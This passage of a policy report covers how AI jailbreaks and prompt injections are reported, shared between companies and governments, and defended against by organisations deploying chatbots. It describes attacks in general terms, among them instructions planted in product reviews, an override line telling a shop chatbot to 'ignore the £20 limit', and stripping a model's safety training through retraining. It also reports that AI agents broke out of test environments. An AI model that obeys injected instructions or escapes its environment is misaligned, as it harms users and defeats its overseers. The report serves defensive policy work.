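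Anthropic's cyber programme already has terms like these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute them to pressure on the company after the government's action against Fable 5, not to any difference in risk. They may be right about the timing, but the risks also differ, because an exploit loses much of its value once the software's owner installs a patch, and no patch exists for a chemical weapon. Even so, researchers must currently choose between a programme that pays them and one that lets them publish.

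People who test a model outside a bounty programme take a legal risk. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaches the companies' usage policies, and a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not protect these testers if its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Some evidence is also illegal to possess, including model-generated images of child sexual abuse, so a tester could commit a crime by saving a screenshot for her report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written in support of a paper with 34 authors, called for better protection for independent researchers.

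Companies also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have an interest in grading it low. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the large companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the case in its published statistics. Anthropic's draft severity scale could provide common criteria for cyber jailbreaks, though not for other subjects.

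### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle reports for all the companies. It would work as follows.

1. It accepts reports all year, after checking who the reporter is.
2. It grades each jailbreak against one set of criteria, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives the companies a limited period for repairs. It can also store shared data for training classifiers.
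4. When the period ends, it helps the finder publish, pays her from a fund to which the companies contribute, and releases statistics on each model's jailbreaks and repair times.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the model for passing on knowledge of attacks. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies on fixes, and published advisories. It normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix is ready, so a company gains little by ignoring a report.

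A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would be harder to run. Criminals and foreign governments would want to steal its collection of working attacks on many companies' models. Grading would require experts in subjects such as virology, and access to the companies' unguarded models for comparison. The clearinghouse would also depend on money from the companies it grades. A levy set several years in advance would give those companies less influence than a yearly donation.

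### One form instead of several

Some of this infrastructure already exists. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is meant to save researchers from reporting the same flaw many times. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Reporting to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme, CERT/CC and MITRE requires filling in at least 45 fields across five forms (5 + 8 + 4 + 13 + 15). FLARE-AI has six required fields and works in four stages.

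1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. They concern whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs her to the proper authorities and does not take the report.
2. She completes the six required fields, and can fill in up to 30 if she has more to say. The site hides questions that don't apply to her case.
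3. The software puts the report into a standard format that other computers can process. It suggests recipients according to the models she has named.
4. She downloads the report and decides who should receive it. The site keeps no copy by default.

The optional fields matter because a company needs to know exactly what to test. The same model may behave differently in a chatbot, through a programming interface, or inside another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most existing forms have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for its version or how the reporter accessed it. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google include a question about whether the flaw is already public, although the answer affects how urgent the repair is.

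Reports can go to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The specialists can also look for the same weakness in products the reporter never tried.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened on 1 July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, but that doesn't commit them to act on reports sent through it. Security researchers tested early versions by entering flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues corrected problems such as unclear terms. They leave it to later research to find out whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

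### From one company to another

Companies could learn much more from each other than they do from bounties alone. Suppose four companies each discover 40% of the jailbreaks that work on all their models, and their discoveries are independent. If they share everything, each will know about 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). The gain would be smaller in practice, because companies tend to find the same easy jailbreaks.

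A company still has reasons to keep a discovery to itself. It paid for the work, and a competitor that contributes nothing would benefit just as much. Reporting the discovery might also reveal how the company's safeguards work, or that they failed.

Of the four company forms in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI come with some provision for coordinating with other organisations. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They suggest that competition is the reason.

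The main private channel is an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The companies in the agreement include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum announced it in March 2025, and it covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to misuse models, and dangerous capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope the companies will use it to share jailbreak data and advice on fixes, and ask them to publish how much they use it.

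There appear to be no public figures on how often the companies exchange jailbreaks. They have good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but an attacker would gain little from knowing, for example, that members sent 60 reports last quarter and that 25 led to a change in another company's classifier. Those two numbers would be enough for an outsider to judge whether the agreement has any effect.

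MITRE offers a channel that doesn't require membership of an industry body. Its public ATLAS catalogue lists the methods attackers use against AI systems. MITRE also collects incident reports and passes anonymised versions to participating organisations. A report can concern any company's system, so one submission can warn many defenders.

The ATLAS form has 53 fields, the most in the survey, though only 15 are compulsory. A company with a security team can complete it, and the recipients get a thorough account. Longpre and colleagues list the form's scope as incidents, which they define as real events that have led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The form is therefore better suited to recording past attacks than to warning competitors about a jailbreak nobody has yet abused.

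### What the American government has set up

Companies see what attackers type, and intelligence agencies may know who those attackers are and what they intend to do. Several American bodies are meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Most were designed for cyberattacks, and jailbreaks are at most a small part of their work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (a different body from CAISI), published a playbook in January 2025 that it describes as a set of voluntary processes for sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook also explains what CISA does with the reports it receives. According to Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, the 33-page playbook includes a checklist covering what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected. About 150 specialists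 contributed, and the work included two exercises in which participants talked through an imagined attack.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Organisations use ISACs to exchange threat reports, and existing ones serve sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The center does not appear to have launched by early December.

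IT-ISAC, the existing center for information technology companies, thinks the new one is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats, it has trusted ways of exchanging sensitive reports with the government, and nothing prevents the government from sending it more information today.

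IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could take over some of its work. But its argument is convincing when applied to phishing emails written with AI, because a bank needs to see those alongside other phishing. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, because the people who can repair a model work at a few AI companies and need prompts and training examples that would be of little use to a water company. A small group for AI developers within an existing center might meet both needs.

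In July 2026 CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a framework for advisory councils on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reports that it has four types of council and an initial term of two years. It draws on a 2006 framework that, according to Andersen, had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. The councils let officials and companies discuss threats and offer advice, but they aren't designed to pass a working jailbreak to the engineers who have to block it.

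Work under the executive order of 2 June 2026 has moved faster. The order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, and the White House announced one, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon are setting it up and that companies take part voluntarily. AI models now find so many software flaws that people struggle to sort the reports. In August, CISA introduced software that checks the reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in VINCE for each one that qualifies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

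Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle as dealing with flaws that AI finds in other software, with no role in handling jailbreaks. If a model finds a hole in a bank's payment system, Gold Eagle can help the bank. If someone tricks the model into explaining how to exploit that hole, FLARE-AI is the more obvious route, though both can lead to VINCE. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government promised too much for Gold Eagle, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

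The government is also considering national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the White House's AI task force discussed these standards on 12 November. AI companies had often taken weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments.

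| Channel | What it handles | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | Published; voluntary |
| AI-ISAC | AI security threats across sectors | No sign of a launch |
| ANCHOR-CI | Advice on protecting infrastructure | Set up in July for two years |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | Operating; voluntary |
| National reporting standards | Safety incidents at AI companies | Under discussion in November |

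### The case for a classified center

Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the research organisation GovAI, thinks all these channels leave out the most dangerous subjects. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), she proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where staff with security clearances from companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information. It would start with biological threats.

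Cyberattacks are common, so a company can learn what they look like from public reports, but attempts to build biological weapons are rare, and governments classify much of what they know about them. A company therefore has to guess which questions a real attacker would ask. Suppose an agency knows that a group has everything it needs for a weapon except a way of storing one ingredient. A classifier that treats questions about storage as harmless would let through the answers the group needs. The center could tell the company to cover that subject.

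Companies would also report suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and signs of foreign misuse. In return, Hersman would bar the government from using these reports to punish the companies and give them seats on the governing body. The center would not collect foreign intelligence itself or enforce domestic law.

Hersman's argument for a classified channel is strong where the government has specific knowledge, but weaker for most jailbreaks, because students and hobbyists find them and fixing them requires no secret information. A classified center might even delay those fixes if companies began sending everything there. Companies may also hesitate to trust the government with evidence of their own models' failures after its treatment of Anthropic in June, which Hersman herself calls seemingly punitive.

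### Legal barriers

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Hersman notes that companies can attract suspicion when they appear to pool information for their mutual benefit. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend, because it doesn't affect prices or the choice of products. An agreement between two companies to delay their new models until both have repaired the flaw is harder to defend. A 2014 joint statement by the US antitrust authorities gives some reassurance about well-designed sharing. Hersman suggests reducing the risk further by combining anonymised data inside a separate body, so that the companies don't exchange it directly.

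Liability can give companies a reason to avoid learning about risks. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that a company's record of a risk might later help someone prove the company was negligent. If a company acknowledges a report and takes three months to act, a victim's lawyer can use the dates as evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this explains some of the silence they have met, though an understaffed safety team would look the same from outside. Companies that use AI have the same fear. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reports its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

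Export-control law restricts the transfer of information that could help someone build weapons. The most convincing proof that a jailbreak works is the dangerous answer it produced, so a report that includes it may be illegal to send. Even showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export. Hersman points out that a company risks civil penalties and criminal liability by sharing such findings, but not by staying silent. The sender can remove the dangerous parts, but then the recipient has to test the prompts to see how serious the problem is. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the law.

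Classification prevents officials from telling companies what they know. Security clearances take a long time and generally go only to US citizens, whereas AI companies employ many foreigners. Agencies can write a second version of a report that leaves out the sources and carries a lower classification. An engineer might then learn that a classifier should block questions about certain equipment, but not why. She may find it hard to persuade her colleagues to accept the extra refusals.

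User privacy limits what companies can pass on, because the evidence of an attack is usually in a customer's conversations. Hersman would not have companies share identifiable user logs. This protects innocent people, who are most of those flagged by a safety classifier, but it also lets an attacker whose account has been closed by one company open an account with another. A company could share identities only after a human reviewer has confirmed the misuse, which would keep most false alarms out of other companies' records.

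The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these barriers for ordinary cyber threats. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures under its rules, and it includes an antitrust exemption. According to CNA, the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

It is less clear that the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definitions concern attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A prompt injection that makes an assistant send out private emails easily fits these definitions. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison probably doesn't, because it doesn't harm the computer system itself. Sharing knowledge of the jailbreaks that could hurt the most people may therefore have the least legal protection.

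The Act may also expire soon. Its original term ran to 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support this. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

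In early December, negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and party leaders were considering joining it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes separate talks on funding the government into late March. Either bill could include another short extension of the Act. If the Act lapses, companies may still share information, but their lawyers will probably take longer to approve it.

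### One jailbreak and two companies

Suppose a graduate student finds a phrasing that makes company A's chatbot answer questions about dangerous chemistry. The same phrasing works on company B's chatbot, but she hasn't tried it because she doesn't want to breach another company's terms. The table shows how her report would move through the channels that exist now. The times are invented.

| Step | Days | Where the report can stall |
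|---|---|---|
| She finds A's bounty, applies and signs the agreement | 7 | The bounty is closed, or A rejects her |
| A repeats the attack and grades it | 3 | She left out the model's version, or A calls the flaw minor |
| A retrains its classifier and tests it | 14 | The new classifier blocks too much chemistry homework |
| A's lawyers allow it to tell B | 10 | They worry about antitrust or export control, or nobody asks them |
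| B repeats the attack on its own model | 3 | A's description is too vague |
| B retrains its classifier and tests it | 14 | B has too few examples, or other work takes priority |

B finishes its repair on day 51, although A confirmed the attack on day 10. The student can't warn B herself without breaking her agreement, or at least risking a dispute about it. If A announces its repair on day 24 and describes the technique, attackers have another 27 days to use it against B. An agreed publication date therefore has to allow for the slowest company affected, not just the one that received the report.

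A could shorten B's work by sending its training examples along with the description. If the examples cut B's retraining from 14 days to 5, B would finish on day 42. But the examples may contain dangerous answers, so A's lawyers would have more concerns about sharing them.

Suppose the student sends one report through FLARE-AI to CERT/CC instead of joining the bounty. She needs a day to write it, and the reviewers need four days to see that B's model may have the same flaw. Both companies then start immediately, take three days to repeat the attack and 14 to retrain, and finish on day 22. B's model is open to attack for 29 fewer days, and A finishes two days earlier.

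A report is also more likely to get through the shorter route. If each step has an 80% chance of success, a report completes all six steps in the table about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Going through CERT/CC leaves four steps between the student and B's new classifier, which raises the chance to about 41% (0.8⁴). More than half the reports would still fail, partly because CERT/CC can notify B but can't make it retrain anything.

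## Adoption by organisations that did not build the defence

Most organisations, like the shop with the refund chatbot, rent their model from an AI company and will never train a classifier of their own. They can buy or download a safeguard, but their own staff have to connect it, decide what it should block, and limit the damage when it fails.

### What an organisation can install

Cloud providers sell filters for the models they host. Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one detector for jailbreak attempts in a user's messages and another for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. In the setup that Microsoft describes, the customer makes four choices:

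1. which of the two kinds of attack to look for
2. where to look, which can be the user's input, the material that the model's tools bring back, or both
3. whether to block an attack or only "annotate" it, which means reporting it and letting it through
4. which models or agents the filter applies to.

The shop could make a mistake at any of these points. If it scans only what customers type, it will miss the malicious product review, which reaches the chatbot through a tool. If it chooses to annotate, the model will still answer unless the shop's own software reads the report and stops it. The filter also has no effect until someone assigns it to the chatbot.

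Prompt Shields also includes Spotlighting, which Microsoft's research division developed. Customers have to switch it on. Its encoding makes documents longer, which raises the bill, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding, which puzzles users. Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting, among other defences, so the shop shouldn't rely on it alone.

An organisation can also download a safeguard model and run it on its own computers. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists two free options: Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies both requests and answers, and LLM-Guard, a set of scanners for prompts and outputs.

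OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a more flexible kind of safety classifier. The model takes a written policy and the text to be judged as input, then returns a verdict and its reasoning. A shop could write a rule against claiming refunds on other people's orders and change the wording the same afternoon. A conventional classifier would need retraining, because it learns the rule from labelled examples instead of a written policy. According to TechInformed, the smaller of the two versions fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so a small company could run it.

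OpenAI admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than its own safety model, which is also slow and costly to run on everything. In some recent launches, the company spent as much as 16% of its total computation on such safety reasoning. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test applies several policies to each text and gives credit only if every label is right, so both models made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts.

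Commercial guard products, such as those from Cisco and Lakera, usually inspect traffic between the application and the model. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, lets customers run Microsoft's text filter on prompts before they reach the model, which saves the cost of answering bad ones, or on the model's answers, which catches harmful output.

| Safeguard | How it connects | What the adopter decides |
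|---|---|---|
| Cloud filter, such as Prompt Shields | A setting on the hosted model, or a call to the provider's service | Kinds of attack, places to scan, block or annotate |
| Open safeguard model, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard | The adopter's software sends it each text and reads the verdict | The policy, the hardware, the response to each verdict |
| Commercial guard product | Usually a gateway in front of the model | Thresholds, exceptions, who reads the alerts |

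An adopter can avoid tying its software to one product by using a library from Mozilla.ai that sends text to different guards and returns their verdicts in a common form. Mozilla.ai's pages on *gpt-oss-safeguard* and the *Azure Prompt Shields guardrail* explain how to use each one.

### What the filter can't know

Even within a single organisation, whether a request is legitimate can depend on who makes it, as with the bank's engineer and the thief. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, gives the example of an instruction to waive a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. This is a valid exception if it comes from a logged-in administrator, but an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator. The shop has the same problem with "ignore the £20 limit for this order", so its own software has to check whether a manager or a customer is typing before the model acts.

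The shop also has to restrict what the chatbot can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) covers ten applications, including a customer-service chatbot. One pattern it recommends for that chatbot is to let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as looking up an order or opening a refund request. No message can then make the chatbot email a list of addresses, because that isn't one of the allowed actions.

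The adopter also has to check the model's answers before users see them. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in a model's instructions and tested nine set-ups with an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When separate software used fixed rules to search each answer before release, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

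Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences, but the result is believable because a program can easily search for a password it already knows. The shop could use the same method to block any answer containing an address other than the customer's own. The method would work much less well against a recipe for poison, because a model can word one in many ways.

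### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. Only five said they had working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Nearly nine in ten lacked the right tools, though the paper gives the count as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer in another. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, so a typical company was probably even less prepared.

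Many security analysts in the study assumed that popular machine-learning software already resisted attacks. One organisation that rented its models said it expected the supplier "to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Organisations adopting a chatbot today can easily make the same assumption.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. The true share may be lower, because some respondents came from an online community for users of ART, the robustness toolbox. Organisations had more defences if they had experienced or expected attacks. Respondents often dismissed an attack because their set-up made it infeasible.

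*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little about attacks because few outsiders had access to their models. That could be a sound judgement for those models, but a public chatbot lacks this protection because anyone can type into it.

Recent surveys have more respondents but broader questions. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled over 3,400 people in 2026. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and that 36% of organisations required human approval for most AI-generated actions. An auditor may not know about their engineers' shutdown plan, so the 56% probably overstates the share of organisations without one. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, 45% of respondents called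 AI risks an urgent priority.

Surveys by security companies deserve more caution, because worrying results help sell their products. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that 15% of respondents had seen a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, but it counted biased outputs as incidents as well as prompt injection. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by Check Point, which bought Lakera. Only 22% of respondents rated their web firewalls effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false positives. The low rating makes sense because these firewalls mostly look for malicious code, while an injected instruction may be ordinary English.

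A Cloud Security Alliance page reports data collected automatically from monitored cloud accounts, so its figures do not depend on what survey respondents know or admit. Of the organisations using AI, 56% had agent software in production, and 29.5% kept at least one AI credential in an insecure place. A thief with that credential could use the model at the owner's expense, and a prompt filter would not prevent the theft.

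Interviews help to explain why organisations fail to adopt safeguards they support. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found that staff in security operations centres recommended safeguards they had not deployed. None of those who proposed fine-tuning a model had done it. One described employees forwarding work data to private email accounts so they could use ChatGPT despite the company's rules. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, points out that even well-resourced teams struggle to evaluate them, and that most adopters have neither the tools nor the guidance of a research laboratory.

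### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. A company that does so gets no filters, account bans or emergency repairs unless it provides them itself. But nobody can withdraw the model overnight, as happened with Fable 5, and customers' messages can stay on the company's own servers. The company can also read the model's internal states, which it needs for an activation probe.

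Retraining is a risk even for an honest adopter. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". If the shop trains an open model on 5,000 old conversations in which its staff were always obliging, the model may learn the shop's tone but become less likely to refuse harmful requests. The shop should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even when the training had nothing to do with safety.

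A malicious user can retrain a model to remove its safety training, as was done to Llama 2 for $200. Research on tamper resistance aims to make this harder. Some methods simulate harmful retraining while the developer is still training the model, so that later attempts progress slowly. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model or keep it out of the training data.

The results so far resemble those for jailbreak defences. Several methods did well in their original tests but failed when other researchers retrained the model differently. Leaving material out of the training data appears to protect models for longer, because the attacker has to teach the model something new. But an attacker who has the missing material can supply it, and some knowledge, such as how to find software flaws, is too useful to leave out. No current method can guarantee that a model will stay safe after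 an attacker downloads it.

Tamper resistance matters most to the developer, who has to decide whether to release a model and can't recall the copies afterwards. It matters less to a shop that runs a customer chatbot. Customers can't retrain the model by typing into the chatbot, so the shop needs good filters and tight permissions whether its model is open or not.

### Comparing products

A buyer would like a score for each product from someone who doesn't sell it. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its computing benchmarks, has come closest. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft that measures a "Resilience Gap":

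gap = share of acceptable answers normally − share of acceptable answers under attack.

MLCommons' draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered 39 text models, using 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. On average, the share of acceptable answers was 19.81 percentage points lower on disguised prompts than on plain ones, and 35 of the models got a lower grade under attack. None earned a security grade above "Good" on a scale that runs up to "Excellent". The results don't name the models, so a buyer can't look up a product.

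The gap can also mislead a buyer who uses it alone. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 98% to 88%, but the second model is safer in both conditions.

The draft used a language model as its judge. MLCommons puts the judge's "false safe" rate at 17.1% and its "false unsafe" rate at 29.7%, and warns against using it for high-stakes decisions. If these rates are the shares of harmful answers the judge misses and harmless answers it wrongly flags, then for a model that gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000, it would flag about 350 (83 harmful and 267 harmless). For a model that gives only 50, it would flag about 324. The models would score 35% and 32%, although the second gives half as many harmful answers.

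Version 0.7, from February 2026, contains no scores, and MLCommons says it is "not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that the judge's accuracy varies with the kind of attack, so they couldn't tell whether a model was weak or the judge was wrong. They decided that publishing comparisons would risk misleading people.

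The method proposed for later versions of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark sorts attacks by how they work, such as by rewording or encoding a request, and puts every prompt in exactly one category. Testers then run each request plain and disguised, and report results by category. A buyer could learn that a product resists encoded requests but not reworded ones, which is much more useful than an average across all attacks. MLCommons had planned to release a full version 1.0 in early 2026, but in June it still listed the 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

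Even a perfect version 0.7 would miss many of the threats to the shop, because the method covers only single messages in English. It excludes long conversations, other languages, and instructions that arrive through tools or documents, such as the malicious product review.

Testing models with long conversations instead of single messages can be enough to overturn their ranking. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models both ways. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by nearly 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products, but that commercial interest does not easily explain changes in both directions.

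A vendor can also train its product on the attack techniques used in the test. The 0.5 draft used publicly known attacks, according to an MLCommons white paper, though MLCommons keeps its exact prompts secret.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure is easier to act on than a percentage because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. But the estimate applies only until somebody publishes the technique, and a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may still be tricked into issuing improper refunds.

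### A trial on the shop's own traffic

The shop can get better evidence from its own messages. Suppose it receives 200,000 messages a month, and 200 of them are fraudulent refund requests that would succeed without a filter. Each of those requests would cost the shop £20, the cap on automatic refunds. Each wrongly blocked message costs £3 in staff time and lost sales. The shop can choose between two filters, each priced at £400 a month.

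| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fee | £0 | £400 | £400 |
| Fraud | £4,000 | £400 | £1,200 |
| Wrongly blocked messages | £0 | £5,994 | £599 |
| Monthly cost | £4,000 | £6,794 | £2,199 |

Filter A would do better than filter B in most benchmarks, but the shop would lose less money with no filter than with A. Filter B saves it about £1,800 a month. With a loss of L per successful attack, filter A costs 6,394 + 20L and filter B costs 999 + 60L. A is therefore cheaper only when L exceeds about £135, so a bank with losses that large might reasonably choose it.

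The shop can measure false positives with a shadow deployment, in which it runs each filter in annotate mode for a month and has someone read the flags. At a minute per flag, the reading takes about 36 hours for filter A and 6 for filter B. To measure missed attacks, the shop needs someone to attack a test copy of the chatbot, both by typing instructions into the chat and by planting them in product reviews. If filter A catches 90 of 100 attacks, its true catch rate for attacks like these is probably between 83% and 94%.

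Fraudsters will adapt after the purchase. If they learn to avoid filter B and it catches only 30%, the monthly cost rises to £3,799, barely less than with no filter. The shop should therefore repeat the attack test every few months.

Researchers are trying to automate this kind of tuning. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method in which the adopter sets the highest rate of missed attacks it will accept. Software then searches for instructions to a judging model that let through as much harmless traffic as possible while staying under that limit, and supplies a statistical guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers or traffic that has changed since the test, so the shop would have to keep testing.

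### Who bears the loss

The person who chooses a safeguard often doesn't bear the harm when it fails. When a shop buys a safeguard for its chatbot, it has a good reason to prevent fraudulent refunds because it pays for them. If the chatbot leaks addresses, though, the customers suffer most of the harm. The safeguard's vendor may lose little in either case. For example, if its contract limits compensation to a year's fees of £4,800 and a leak costs the shop £50,000, the shop bears at least £45,200 even if the vendor was at fault.

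A vendor that sets the default threshold also has some reason to block too much, because missing a famous attack brings bad publicity, while hardly anyone hears about a customer who gave up after a wrongful refusal. The shop can correct this by choosing the threshold itself, using evidence like the table above.

A buyer can also change these incentives through the contract. The most useful terms would give the shop:

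- permission to attack the product in a test environment
- notice before the vendor changes a model or a default threshold
- a deadline for repairing a confirmed bypass
- access to the records of what the filter blocked
- compensation that bears some relation to the likely loss.

A small shop has little power to negotiate with a cloud provider, but governments and large banks have more, and the terms they win may become standard for everyone. A large buyer's tender could require the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that came with FAR.AI's leaderboard, which consists of defences that leading developers already run.

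### What standards and laws require

The main American guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks and a taxonomy of attacks, but neither sets a minimum level of robustness. An organisation has to follow them only if a contract, a regulator or its own policy requires it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary unless a customer demands it. It requires a company to assess its AI risks, choose measures against them and keep improving how it manages them. MLCommons designed its benchmark to produce records that an auditor can use when checking a company against the standard. A certificate is good evidence that a vendor has a process for dealing with attacks, but weak evidence that its filter stops them.

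The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties that depend on what an organisation does with AI. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to carry out and document adversarial testing, even if they release the weights. Using one of these models doesn't by itself place a shop under the same duty.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so companies will depend on technical standards and regulators to learn what "appropriate" means.

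These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

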